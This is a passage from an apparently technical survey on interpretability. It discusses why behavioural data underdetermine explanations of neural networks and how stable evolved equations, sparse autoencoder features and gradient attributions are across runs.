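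*The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (Anderson, 1978) makes a related argument about the debate over whether people store mental images as picture-like representations or as propositions, which are abstract statements about objects and their relations. In Anderson's view, behavior alone could not settle the debate. Predicting behavior requires specifying both a representation and the processes that use it, and a change in the processes can compensate for a change in the representation.

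The proof shows how to build the imitation. Suppose a theory encodes a stimulus as an internal representation, changes it with a process T, and converts it into a response with a process D. Let f translate each of these representations into the format of a rival theory, without merging any two. The rival theory can then use the processes

T* = f · T · f⁻¹
D* = D · f⁻¹

where the rightmost step comes first. In other words, T* translates the representation back, applies T and translates the result forward again. The rival gives the same response to every stimulus. It also goes through the same sequence of steps, so it can match reaction times if it performs each step fast enough.

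Anderson gave an example in which these translated processes aren't contrived. In a well-known experiment, people judge whether a rotated letter is normal or a mirror image. In a picture theory, they might turn a grid of filled and empty cells in small steps until the letter is upright, then compare it with a stored copy. In the propositional version, they hold a list of statements about the letter's lines and angles, and change the letter's stated orientation in equally small steps. Both versions need more steps for a letter that is further from upright.

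Evolved programs can also store different quantities and still produce the same behavior. A program for the rat could store the values of the two ports, or their sum and difference. Either pair determines the other, so a researcher can rewrite the updates to give exactly the same choices. A researcher who looks for brain activity that tracks the left port's value therefore can't be sure from the evolved program that the rat's brain uses that value.

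Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. One objection concerns the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories, so that translating between them preserves every distinction. A list of propositions that records only that one line is to the left of another loses the distance between them, and no translation can recover the picture. A theory that uses the list and one that uses the picture could then predict different behavior. Anderson's proof therefore applies to broad families of theories that are flexible enough to copy one another, and many specific theories remain testable.

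Anderson still saw reason to build models despite this result, because few models account for all the known facts, and an experiment that refutes one model also refutes every model equivalent to it. Anderson also thought that parsimony and efficiency might narrow the choice between models, and that physiological data might settle it.

### Many models that fit almost equally well

When data are noisy, hypotheses can be hard to tell apart even if their predictions differ slightly. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. If a statistician wants a linear formula that uses five out of 30 variables, there are about 140,000 sets of five to choose from, and usually many of them give errors within 1 percent of the lowest. In the three such formulas Breiman uses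 as an illustration, the only variable that appears in more than one is x₈, which has a coefficient of −0.6 in one formula and −13.2 in another. Each formula would give a reader a different idea of which variables matter. Neural networks behave similarly. Breiman trained a small network 100 times from different starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that modelers can't determine which of these models generated the data. Breiman suggested averaging over many of them. This makes predictions more accurate and stable, but a person can't read an average of a hundred formulas.

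A trained network usually gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, so noise is less of a problem than with an animal. But a short formula seldom fits a network exactly, so the researcher still has to choose among imperfect formulas. *Diversified Residual Symbolic Regression* (2026) points out that formulas with similar total error often make their errors on different observations. If one cart formula fails near the center and another fails at high speed, the researcher might choose between them based on what the explanation is for.

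### Taking the shortest

The usual tie-breaker is to prefer the shortest hypothesis. Of the four cart formulas, x has one node and −2v has three, so a search would return x. But suppose the researcher had recorded position as y, measured from the left end of the track, 3 meters from the center, and velocity as w, in half-meters per second, positive to the left. Then x becomes y − 3, with three nodes, and −2v becomes w, with one. The search would return a controller that brakes the cart instead of one that drives it away from the center, even though the network and its behavior are the same. Changing the list of operators, or how many nodes each one counts for, can also reverse a ranking.

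A more general measure is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. It also depends on the programming language. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a constant, roughly the size of a program that translates between them. The constant may hardly matter for an object with a very long description. But a hypothesis that people can read is short, so the constant can be larger than the differences in length between candidates.

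Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, object that the usual approach involves three heuristic choices: a measure of error, a measure of complexity and a rule for picking from the Pareto front. They replace all three with one quantity, the description length, which is approximately

BIC/2 − ln p(m)

where p(m) is the prior plausibility of model m, which they estimate from how often each operator appears in a collection of formulas. In a test with points scattered around a straight line, their method generally recovered the line, while PySR with default settings overfitted badly when the noise was high.

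They grant that the choice of the prior, p(m), is in a sense arbitrary, but argue that it is at least explicit and that its influence fades as the data grow. With enough data, the method selects the true model under any prior that does not rule that model out. This guarantee doesn't help when the data can't distinguish the candidates. If v = −0.5x in every row, a·x and b·v fit equally well and have the same number of constants, so the choice between them depends on p(m) even with a million rows.

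### Goals and planning errors

Choosing the simplest hypothesis has a deeper problem when each hypothesis splits behavior into a goal and a way of pursuing it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether an AI system could learn what people want by watching what they do. Because people make systematic mistakes, the system has to infer both a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behavior, including the mistakes. A pair fits if p(R) equals the person's actual policy π.

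Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the environment and the complete policy, so further observation would add nothing. Every reward function still fits, because for any R there is a planner that ignores it and produces π anyway. This is no surprise when any planner is allowed, and the natural response is to prefer simple pairs. They argue as follows that this does not help:

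1. A short program can compute the policy from any pair that fits, by applying p to R. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A short program can also turn the policy into pairs that nobody would accept. In one, the person wants nothing and the planner just outputs π. In another, the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do, so each action in π earns 1 and every other action earns 0. In a third, the person wants the opposite and always picks the worst action.
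3. These degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.
4. A reasonable pair has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. The policy does not contain this information, so the reasonable pair is more complex.

If all four steps are right, a search for the simplest pair would favor a degenerate one. In a separate argument, the observer starts with a reasonable pair, reverses the sign of the reward function, and has the planner minimize instead of maximize. The new pair has the opposite goal but fits the behavior equally well and is about as simple.

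In the rat program, reversing the signs of both `scale` and β leaves their product the same. A rat that likes the reward and prefers the port it values more therefore behaves exactly like one that dislikes the reward and prefers the port it values less. Researchers exclude the second rat by requiring β to be positive. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they are about what counts as rational and an observer can't learn them from behavior.

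The result depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the theorem would be false in a language designed to give the reasonable pair a one-symbol name. But whoever designed that language would already need to know the reasonable pair. Their theorem requires only that a few basic operations, such as applying a planner or reversing a sign, can be written as short programs.

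A goal compresses behavior, but this doesn't distinguish it from the degenerate pairs, which can use the same compression. "It wants to reach the center" accounts for thousands of pushes and is far shorter than a list of them. But a planner with no goal can still contain the instruction "work out what something that wanted to reach the center would do, and do that".

Step 4 is the weakest part of the argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. They argue for it on the grounds that biases vary in detailed ways, that people disagree with one another and even with themselves about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple method despite a long search. If somebody found one, the reasonable pair might be about as simple as the degenerate pairs, so simplicity still wouldn't distinguish it from them. The argument about opposite goals doesn't depend on step 4.

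People can judge each other's goals, often in similar ways, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Their argument covers only behavior, so evidence from inside a brain or a network might still help. All the pairs predict the same actions, so the choice between them matters mainly to someone who wants to act on the inferred goals, for example by building a machine to help the person achieve them.

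### Partial remedies

Algebra can show when two hypotheses are the same function written in different forms. An ordinary simplifier applies one rule at a time and discards the old form, so an early choice can prevent a better simplification later. *Equality saturation* keeps every form in a graph that groups equal subexpressions together. It adds a new form whenever a rule applies, stops when the rules produce nothing new, and then extracts the simplest form in the group. Given rules for multiplying out brackets and combining constants, it would put −2x − 3v and 3·(−(2/3)·x − v) in the same group, so the researcher could count them as one hypothesis.

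Like other thorough simplifiers, equality saturation becomes slow as expressions grow, and it can find only equivalences that follow from its rules. It can merge two constants multiplied together in one formula, but ordinary algebra rules would not show that `scale` and β are redundant, because their redundancy depends on how the values build up over many trials.

When candidates make the same predictions on the recorded data but different ones elsewhere, the researcher can compute each candidate's prediction for many possible states and collect new data at a state where the predictions are far apart. For the four cart formulas, one test from rest at 1 meter is enough, because the predicted pushes are 1, 2, 0 and −1. Such a test separates only the candidates the search has already found. It can't separate the look-back and plan-ahead programs, because they always make the same choices.

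If no better experiment is available, the researcher can report a set of good candidates and rely only on what they have in common. For example, *Probabilistic Symbolic Regression for Equation Discovery via Operator-induced and Regularized Symbolic Forests* (2025) lists the ten most probable expressions for Coulomb's law at several levels of noise. The law gives the force between two electric charges as a constant times q₁q₂/(εr²). With no noise, and at the lowest level of noise shown, all ten expressions have the correct form. At the highest level, the best expression contains the correct term plus an incorrect one in 1/r, while the other nine contain sin(q₁) and lack the correct term. This disagreement is a useful warning, but at the level just below, all ten have the same form, which includes the incorrect 1/r term. Agreement among candidates is therefore weak evidence that they are right,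 especially when one search produced them all.

Another option is to claim less. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Regression Gradients*, starts from the fact that a classifier's internal score is partly arbitrary. The fixed-strength cart's network pushes right when s = −x − v|v|/2 is positive. A network that computed s + s³ instead would push the same way in every state, and an ordinary search would have to reproduce the useless cube as well. Wetzel's method looks only for the quantity that the decision is based on. If the network computes f = φ(g), where g is that quantity and φ is some invertible function, then

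∇f = φ′(g)·∇g

The gradients of f and g therefore lie along the same line at every input, and only their lengths depend on φ. When the cart is 3 meters left of the center and moving right at 1 m/s, the gradient of s is (−1, −1) and the gradient of s + s³ is (−19.75, −19.75). They are identical once rescaled to length 1. Wetzel computes these rescaled gradients for the network and uses PySR to search for an expression whose own rescaled gradients match them. The method can't recover φ or the threshold for the decision, and it fails if there is only one input variable, because every gradient then lies along the same line.

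Wetzel tested the method on six classifiers with two to six inputs, and reports the exact form of the decision formula in four cases and a good approximation in two. One of the approximations is especially informative. The true rule compared this ratio with 1:

x₁x₂ / ((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²)

The search returned a difference instead:

x₁x₂ − ((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²)

Wetzel describes this as a failure to learn the division and suggests that the search found an approximation to it. But the ratio is greater than 1 exactly when the difference is greater than 0, so the two formulas put every example in the same class. The training labels did not require the network to compute a ratio, and the difference may better describe what it learned. Wetzel leaves open why a network should represent the intended quantity for inputs far from the boundary between classes. *Closed-Form Interpretation of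 Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients* (2024) extends the method to single neurons inside a network, again by matching rescaled gradients.

### Looking inside the network

If hypotheses agree on every input, we can only distinguish them by examining the system's internal steps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether examining these steps leads to a single explanation. They trained networks small enough that they could list possible explanations exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or by checking separately for each of the two combinations that make XOR true.

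They first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still gave every correct answer on their own, and then for logic gates consistent with the activity of each unit. They found 85 circuits, with an average of 536 interpretations each. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for units that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm's steps would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so even a perfect result on the intervention test did not show which algorithm the network used.

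Larger networks had more explanations. As the number of units per hidden layer increased from two to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. No network had only one circuit interpretation. Choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one. Training a network to compute several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions.

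These counts need some caution because two true-or-false inputs have only four combinations, which makes the tests easier to pass than they would be in a realistic task. The counts also treat the same algorithm in two different places as two explanations, a distinction that matters more to someone who wants to edit the network than to someone who wants to know what it computes. But the problem also occurs outside logic functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their output.

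Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for all the network's internal states and to justify leaving any part out. They also question whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Likewise, either the look-back or the plan-ahead program is enough to predict the rat's next choice. But someone who plans to erase the rat's memory of the last reward between trials needs to know which program is right, because only the look-back program still depends on that memory.

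## Whether repeated runs give the same explanation

Even when the data clearly favor one hypothesis, an evolutionary search may not return it every time. The search picks its starting expressions, parents and mutations at random, so a second run on the same table can end with a different equation. Suppose a researcher searches three times for a formula that describes the cart network with the adjustable motor:

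| Run | Equation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.96·(x + v) | 0.995 |
| 2 | −0.95·x − 0.97·v | 0.995 |
| 3 | −0.96·x − 1.41·sin(v) | 0.98 |

All three runs fit the data about equally well, but each gives a different expression. The first two lead to the same conclusion, that the network pulls toward the center and brakes, giving position and velocity about equal weight. The third implies that the braking gets weaker above about 1.6 m/s, where the sine starts to fall. The average R² would not reveal this disagreement.

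### Twenty searches for one energy function

Kanaujia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Density Estimators for Unnormalized Distributions*, list their equations seed by seed, so a reader can check all three kinds of agreement. (A seed is the number that starts a computer's sequence of random choices.) They trained neural networks to estimate how probable each state of a physical system is, then used PySR to turn the estimates into a formula for the system's energy. In one test, the system was a grid of 64 sites, and each site contributed

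4x₀⁴ + 5x₀² − 2x₀x₁ − 2x₀x₂

to the energy, where x₀ is the value at the site and x₁ and x₂ are the values at two neighboring sites. These are four of the 20 results:

| Run | Equation | R² against the true energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.01x₀⁴ + 5.17x₀² − 2.06x₀x₁ − 2.06x₀x₂ | 0.999 |
| 6 | 3.65x₀⁶ + 5.01x₀² − 2.01x₀x₁ − 2.08x₀x₂ | 0.998 |
| 7 | 2.09x₀⁴ + 5.88x₀² − 2.09x₀x₁ − 2.09x₀x₂ | 0.996 |
| 10 | 6.68x₀² − 2.05x₀x₁ − 2.05x₀x₂ | 0.982 |

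R² was at least 0.982 in all 20 runs, but only five equations had exactly the right terms. Nine others had all the right terms plus up to 12 wrong ones. The remaining six had no fourth power. Run 6 has the wrong form but fits better than run 7, which has the right one, so R² would not have helped in choosing between them.

Some conclusions vary much less between runs than the expressions do. All 20 equations contain both products of neighboring values, so any one of them shows that neighbors interact and how. But how fast the energy grows at large values differs from run to run.

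Counting terms also exaggerates some of the differences. In run 13, the terms 1.71x₀ − 0.83x₁ − 0.83x₂ almost cancel in the total energy, apart from any effects at the edges of the grid, though a count would treat them as three mistakes. They nearly cancel because the total energy adds up the contributions of all the sites, and each site's value appears once as x₀, once as x₁ and once as x₂.

Kanaujia and colleagues conclude that their methods perform reliably across runs, which is true of the fit in this test. The equation in their main results comes from run 1, which has the lowest error of the 20 runs.

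Another of their tests had the opposite problem, in that the form of the equation was stable across runs but the fit was not. The true energy was a sum of 32 copies of x₁⁴ − 6x₁² − 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂². In 17 of 18 runs the equation had all four correct terms, and no run added more than one wrong term, yet R² ranged from 0.994 down to 0.089. The first two terms describe two valleys, and the term −0.5x₁ makes one valley deeper than the other. In the runs that included this term, its coefficient varied from −0.34 to −1.96, so the equations also differed on how much deeper that valley is.

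### Other sources of variation

Fixing the seed doesn't always make a run repeatable. PySR's populations evolve in parallel, and if they exchange expressions at slightly different times, the same seed can lead to different results. In a pipeline like that of Kanaujia and colleagues, a new seed can also change the neural network that supplies the data, so some of the variation may come from the network rather than the search.

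A time limit has a similar effect, because a faster computer completes more iterations in an hour. A longer run can also change which equation PySR selects, even if it doesn't find a better short equation. If it finds a long equation with a much lower loss, the short one can exceed PySR's limit on loss, although it is still on the Pareto front.

Repeated runs with the same operators can't show whether different operators would give a different equation. Two researchers who allow different operators may each get the same equation on every run, even if their two equations differ. The third cart equation could include a sine only because sine was an allowed operator. Kanaujia and colleagues chose their operators using what they knew about each system, so the agreement among their runs depends partly on that knowledge.

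The data sample matters too. When Kanaujia and colleagues trained the neural network on 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 samples from a variant of the grid, the search found the right form each time, but the coefficient of x₀⁴, which should have been 4, was 3.5, 4.2 and 3.9. One equation at each size isn't enough to tell how much of the variation came from the sample and how much from chance in the search.

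Retraining the target network differs from rerunning the search, because the new network may work differently. Suppose a researcher trains five cart networks and runs five searches on each. If the five equations for each network agree but the equations differ between networks, the difference probably lies in the networks. If the equations for a single network disagree, the researcher can't say much about differences between networks. With only one search per network, the researcher couldn't tell whether differences came from the networks or from the search.

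Searches that use a language model add the prompt and the model to this list. Rewording the prompt can lead the search to a different theory. A company can also update or withdraw its model, after which nobody can repeat the search exactly. Researchers can still rescore the programs the search produced if someone saved them. The starting program can matter more than the seed, as it did in DisCo's planning task.

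### The 2025 revision of SRBench

Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, revised the SRBench benchmark and ran 25 symbolic regression methods 30 times on each of 24 datasets, up from 10 runs per dataset in the original. Half of the new datasets are ordinary prediction problems. The other half come from science, and most of these have an accepted equation to find. Settings were tuned separately for each run, for up to six hours, before a one-hour search, so two runs of the same method could differ in their settings as well as their seeds.

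For each dataset, the benchmark plots the share of runs that reach each level of R² from 0 to 1, and reports the area under this curve. That area equals the average R² over the 30 runs, with negative values counted as zero, so it gives little information about the spread. A method that scores 0.8 every time and one that scores 1.0 in 24 runs and 0 in the other six both get an area of 0.8. This difference matters a great deal for an explanation, and only the full curve shows it.

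The main comparison of methods is more optimistic still, because it uses only the best of the 30 runs on each dataset. A method that succeeds in one run out of ten has a 96 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 30 runs. Aldeia and colleagues say that using the best run represents a user who also performs 30 runs. On this measure, three forms of genetic programming (Brush, GP-GOMEA and GPZGD) were among the leading methods. In a thesis chapter on the same benchmark, Aldeia also ranked the methods separately for each dataset and seed. EQL, which trains a small neural network built from mathematical operators, then had the best average rank for accuracy, but it was only 20th of 25 for the size of its expressions.

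Aldeia and colleagues searched the results of every method and run for known equations and found only one, Leavitt's law, which relates the brightness of certain stars to their pulsation period, P. The recovered equation, −0.94·log P, is listed as having three nodes, which implies that log P was already an input and the search only had to find a straight line.

Kepler's third law shows how a good fit can go with a wrong law. The law says that a planet's period grows as the 3/2 power of its distance a from the sun. The closest equation was

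1.98·tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78

and its R² on test data was 1.00 to two decimal places. But tanh levels off, so this equation implies that sufficiently distant planets all have about the same period. The dataset has only six planets, and the test used a quarter of the data, so at most two planets decided the score.

The success rate is low partly because the test is hard. The scientific datasets are small or noisy, and the benchmark rescales every variable by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This rescaling keeps linear laws linear but turns Kepler's simple power law into an expression with extra constants. The success rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a search would recover a law from thousands of clean outputs of a trained network.

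### One transformer and five laws of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known case of unstable equations in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. They wanted to know whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravitation, which says the force between a planet and its star is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

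The transformer doesn't output forces, so Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict the strength of the force, using 9,000 systems with one planet each and a few points from 1,000 others. They then took five random samples of 1,000 predictions from those other systems. For each sample, they ran PySR three times, with the masses and the distance as inputs, and kept the equation with the best score:

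| Sample | Force proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three don't contain the distance. An unstable search could produce such a list even from good predictions. To control for this, Vafa and colleagues replaced the transformer with a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and predicted each force from the two most similar training examples. The same search on the same five samples then returned Newton's law every time.

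The control rules out PySR, with these settings, finding Newton's law only occasionally or not at all. The difference must therefore have come from the transformer's predictions, which is strong evidence that those predictions did not follow Newton's law.

The disagreement among the five searches is much weaker evidence for the further claim that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. All five samples were random draws from one network's predictions, so even if the network used different laws for different solar systems, each sample would contain about the same mixture of them. A more likely explanation is that no short formula in m₁, m₂ and r describes the predictions, so each search settled on a different poor approximation. The control doesn't rule this out, because it tested the search only where there was a short formula to find, and a search that is stable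 there can still be unstable when no such formula exists.

The equations also support this. The cosine of a cosine lies between 0.54 and 1, so the second and fifth equations can hardly vary. The planets in the simulation have at most a thousandth of the sun's mass, so if the search received masses in units of the sun's mass, whichever of these two equations uses the planet's mass is practically constant.

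Repeating the search on a single sample with new seeds would show how much of the disagreement comes from the search. Adding errors as large as the transformer's to the true forces would show whether the search can still find Newton's law. Scoring each of the five equations on the other four samples would also help, since all five may fit about equally badly.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions when training the transformer. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers, random at first, so the transformer had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly. The best linear readout of the learned lists accounted for 86 percent of the variation in the true coordinates.

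Liu and colleagues switched the transformer to continuous coordinates, added noise to the past positions during training so that it learned to correct small errors, and varied how many past positions it could use. When the transformer could use only the last two positions, a linear readout of its activations recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. When it could use 100, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but a readout could recover the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. The transformer with 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, although it seemed to continue a curve rather than compute a force.

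The reply shows that the failure was not inevitable for transformers, but it doesn't show that a search would now return the same law for every sample. Liu and colleagues looked for quantities they already had in mind, and they list symbolic regression as a future step. Their task was also easier because the sun's mass was the same in every system, so the force depended only on the planet's position. The results do show that two accurate networks of the same general type can represent different quantities, so if the equations from two training runs differ, they may both be right.

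### Features found by gradient descent

Explanations found by gradient descent also vary between runs. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers train it by gradient descent and then try to describe what each feature responds to. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of these autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights.

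The features have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs them up to make the average similarity as high as possible. Each feature has two lists of weights, one for detecting it and one for adding it back into the activations. They counted a feature as shared if both lists led to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.)

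Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders for a small language model, Pythia 160M, shared 42 percent of their features when each had about 33,000. When they compared nine autoencoders, about 35 percent of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. For the larger Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared only 30 percent. Longer training increased the overlap, and using more features reduced it. An older design that penalizes the total activity of the features was more stable than a newer one that keeps a fixed number of features active.

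Many unshared features were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other autoencoder was unrelated. A clear description of a feature is therefore not evidence that another run would find it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of what the language model uses.

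These figures don't show whether evolved equations are more or less stable than autoencoder features. An equation with four terms is very different from a list of 33,000 features, and counting exact matches, of which there were five in 20 runs, is a stricter test than measuring the share of features that recur. Comparing equations term by term would be closer to what Paulo and Belrose did. In the grid experiment, three of the four correct terms appeared in every run, but that problem had a short exact answer, and nobody knows whether a language model's activations have one.

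### What to report

A researcher who publishes an evolved equation as an explanation can make its stability easy to judge by reporting the following:

1. The number of runs, decided in advance, and the equation selected in each. A single good equation doesn't show how often the search finds it. Ten runs that all agree are still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a 26 percent chance that the next run will disagree. With 30 runs, the figure drops to about 10 percent.
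2. The median and worst fit as well as the best, on data that played no part in fitting or choosing the equations. Choosing the best run and reporting its score on the same data makes the score too high.
3. How often each equation and each term appears after simplification, and how closely the equations' predictions agree on a common set of inputs. Without simplification, two versions of the same function count as a disagreement. Comparing predictions catches the opposite case, in which equations with the same terms have very different constants.
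4. The main conclusion in words, written before the repeat runs, and the number of runs that support it. Readers will remember "neighbors interact" rather than a list of coefficients, and it is easy to find a conclusion that fits every equation after seeing them all.
5. Separate repeats with a new data sample, a different set of operators, a longer search and a retrained network. Changing one thing at a time shows where a disagreement comes from. Several searches on each network are necessary to separate differences between networks from chance in the search.
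6. The same search on a target with a known formula, with and without errors as large as those the best equation leaves on the real target. Clean data shows whether the search can find the right answer at all, and noisy data shows whether a failure on the real target means anything.
7. The settings, software version, computing time and number of expressions tested, along with the full Pareto front from each run. With the fronts, other researchers can apply a different selection rule without repeating the search. If a language model wrote the programs, the record should also include its exact version, the prompts and every program it produced, because the model may no longer be available.

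## Faithfulness compared with gradient-based methods

Thirty runs of an evolutionary search can agree on an equation that has little to do with how the network works, and explanations found with gradients can have the same problem. To compare the two approaches directly, researchers would have to explain the same trained network both ways and test both explanations in the same way. The studies that come closest use different networks, or measures that suit only one kind of explanation, so most of the evidence comes from separate experiments on each approach.

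### What gradient methods produce

*Saliency*, the simplest gradient-based explanation, is the gradient of an output with respect to each input. For an image classifier, it gives a map with one value per pixel. The fixed-strength cart has the score −x − v|v|/2. When the cart is 3 meters left of the center and moving right at 1 m/s, its score is 2.5 and the saliency is −1 for both position and velocity. These values are accurate only for small changes. If the cart were moving at 2 m/s, they would give a score of 1.5, but the correct score is 1.

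*Integrated gradients* compares the input with a reference input, called the baseline, and divides the difference in output among the inputs. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give a formula that, for input j and baseline b, amounts to

attributionⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ(b + α(x − b)) dα

The integral averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the actual input (α = 1). The formula multiplies this average by the difference between input j's actual and baseline values.

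If the baseline is a cart at rest at the center, its score is 0. The gradient for position is −1 all along the line, so position gets (−3)·(−1) = 3. The gradient for velocity goes from 0 to −1 and averages −0.5, so velocity gets 1·(−0.5) = −0.5. The attributions add up to 2.5, the difference between the state's score and the baseline's. With a baseline at the center moving right at 2 m/s, velocity would get +1.5 instead. The network and the state are the same, but velocity now appears to count toward a push to the right.

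LIME and most forms of SHAP use only the network's outputs, although people often group both with gradient-based methods. Some versions of SHAP for neural networks do use gradients. SHAP measures how much, on average, adding an input to different sets of the other inputs changes the output.

Other methods train their explanatory parts by gradient descent. A sparse autoencoder finds features in a network's activations, but it doesn't describe how the network gets from one set of activations to the next. A *transcoder* is meant to do this. It receives the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output using a small number of active features:

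features = JumpReLU(W₁ · input)
output ≈ W₂ · features

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Ameisen and colleagues use it in a cross-layer transcoder, where each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest one they trained for an 18-layer language model has 10 million features, about 88 of which are active on an average token.

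An *attribution graph* links these features to show how they lead to one output on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate outputs and the transcoder's errors. A link's strength is the source's activation multiplied by how much the target changes per unit of that activation. To keep the links this simple, Ameisen and colleagues hold fixed the model's attention, which moves information between tokens. As a result, the graphs can omit the main step. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the text after "(B)" but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to explain attention as well.

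These methods leave different amounts of work for a person:

| Explanation | What it returns | What a person still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | One number per input, for one case | How the inputs combine, and what happens further away |
| Integrated gradients | One number per input, relative to a baseline | Whether the baseline is sensible, and what rule produced the numbers |
| Sparse autoencoder or transcoder | A long list of features and when each is active | What each feature means |
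| Attribution graph | Features and links for one prompt | Which features belong together, and whether the links hold on other prompts |
| Evolved equation | A formula for an output | What its inputs mean, and whether its terms match steps inside the network |

Attribution graphs can take considerable work to interpret, because a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. Researchers also have to group related features by hand. When Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that a model completes with the word "during", no single feature was active on all of them. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate part of this grouping.

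### Whether an explanation depends on the network

An explanation of a trained network should change if the network's weights do. Adebayo and colleagues checked this for several kinds of saliency map by replacing the weights with random ones, one layer after another from the output down. They also trained networks on shuffled image labels until the networks fitted more than 95 percent of those labels, then compared the maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

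Plain gradients passed both checks, but guided backpropagation failed. This method discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. Its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random, so they could not have shown what the network had learned.

With many layers randomized, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of its values were no longer related to the original ones. The outline comes from the factor xⱼ − bⱼ. If the baseline is a black image, this factor is the image itself, so the image's shapes appear in the map almost regardless of the gradients. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces similar pictures.

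Later work questioned how much the checks prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. On specially made images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomized weights. Researchers still use the checks, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). A map that fails them is useless for finding faults in a trained network, but a map that depends on the weights can still be wrong about what they do.

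An equation that a search fits to a network's outputs will normally change when the weights do, because the outputs change. But if researchers refit the equation's constants to outside data, as Cranmer and colleagues did with their dark matter formula, those constants would be the same for any network that led to the same form of equation.

### Predictions for new inputs

A researcher can test an evolved equation by comparing its predictions with the network's outputs on inputs the search did not use. Attributions are harder to test because they don't directly predict outputs, though people often use them as predictions anyway. For example, if income has a positive attribution in a loan decision, an applicant may assume a higher income would raise the chance of approval.

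*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can fail for a broad class of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Methods in this class are *complete*, meaning that their attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. They are also *linear* in the sense that if the network's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each attribution depends only on that input's own function.

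The inference fails in the cart example. Suppose another network computes the score −x + v² − 1.5v for a cart moving right. With a cart at rest at the center as the baseline, velocity at 1 m/s gets an attribution of −0.5 in both networks. But a slight increase in speed from there lowers the original network's score and raises the other network's. The plain gradient for velocity shows this difference, since it is −1 in the original and +0.5 in the other. A search given the scores at a range of speeds would also find different equations.

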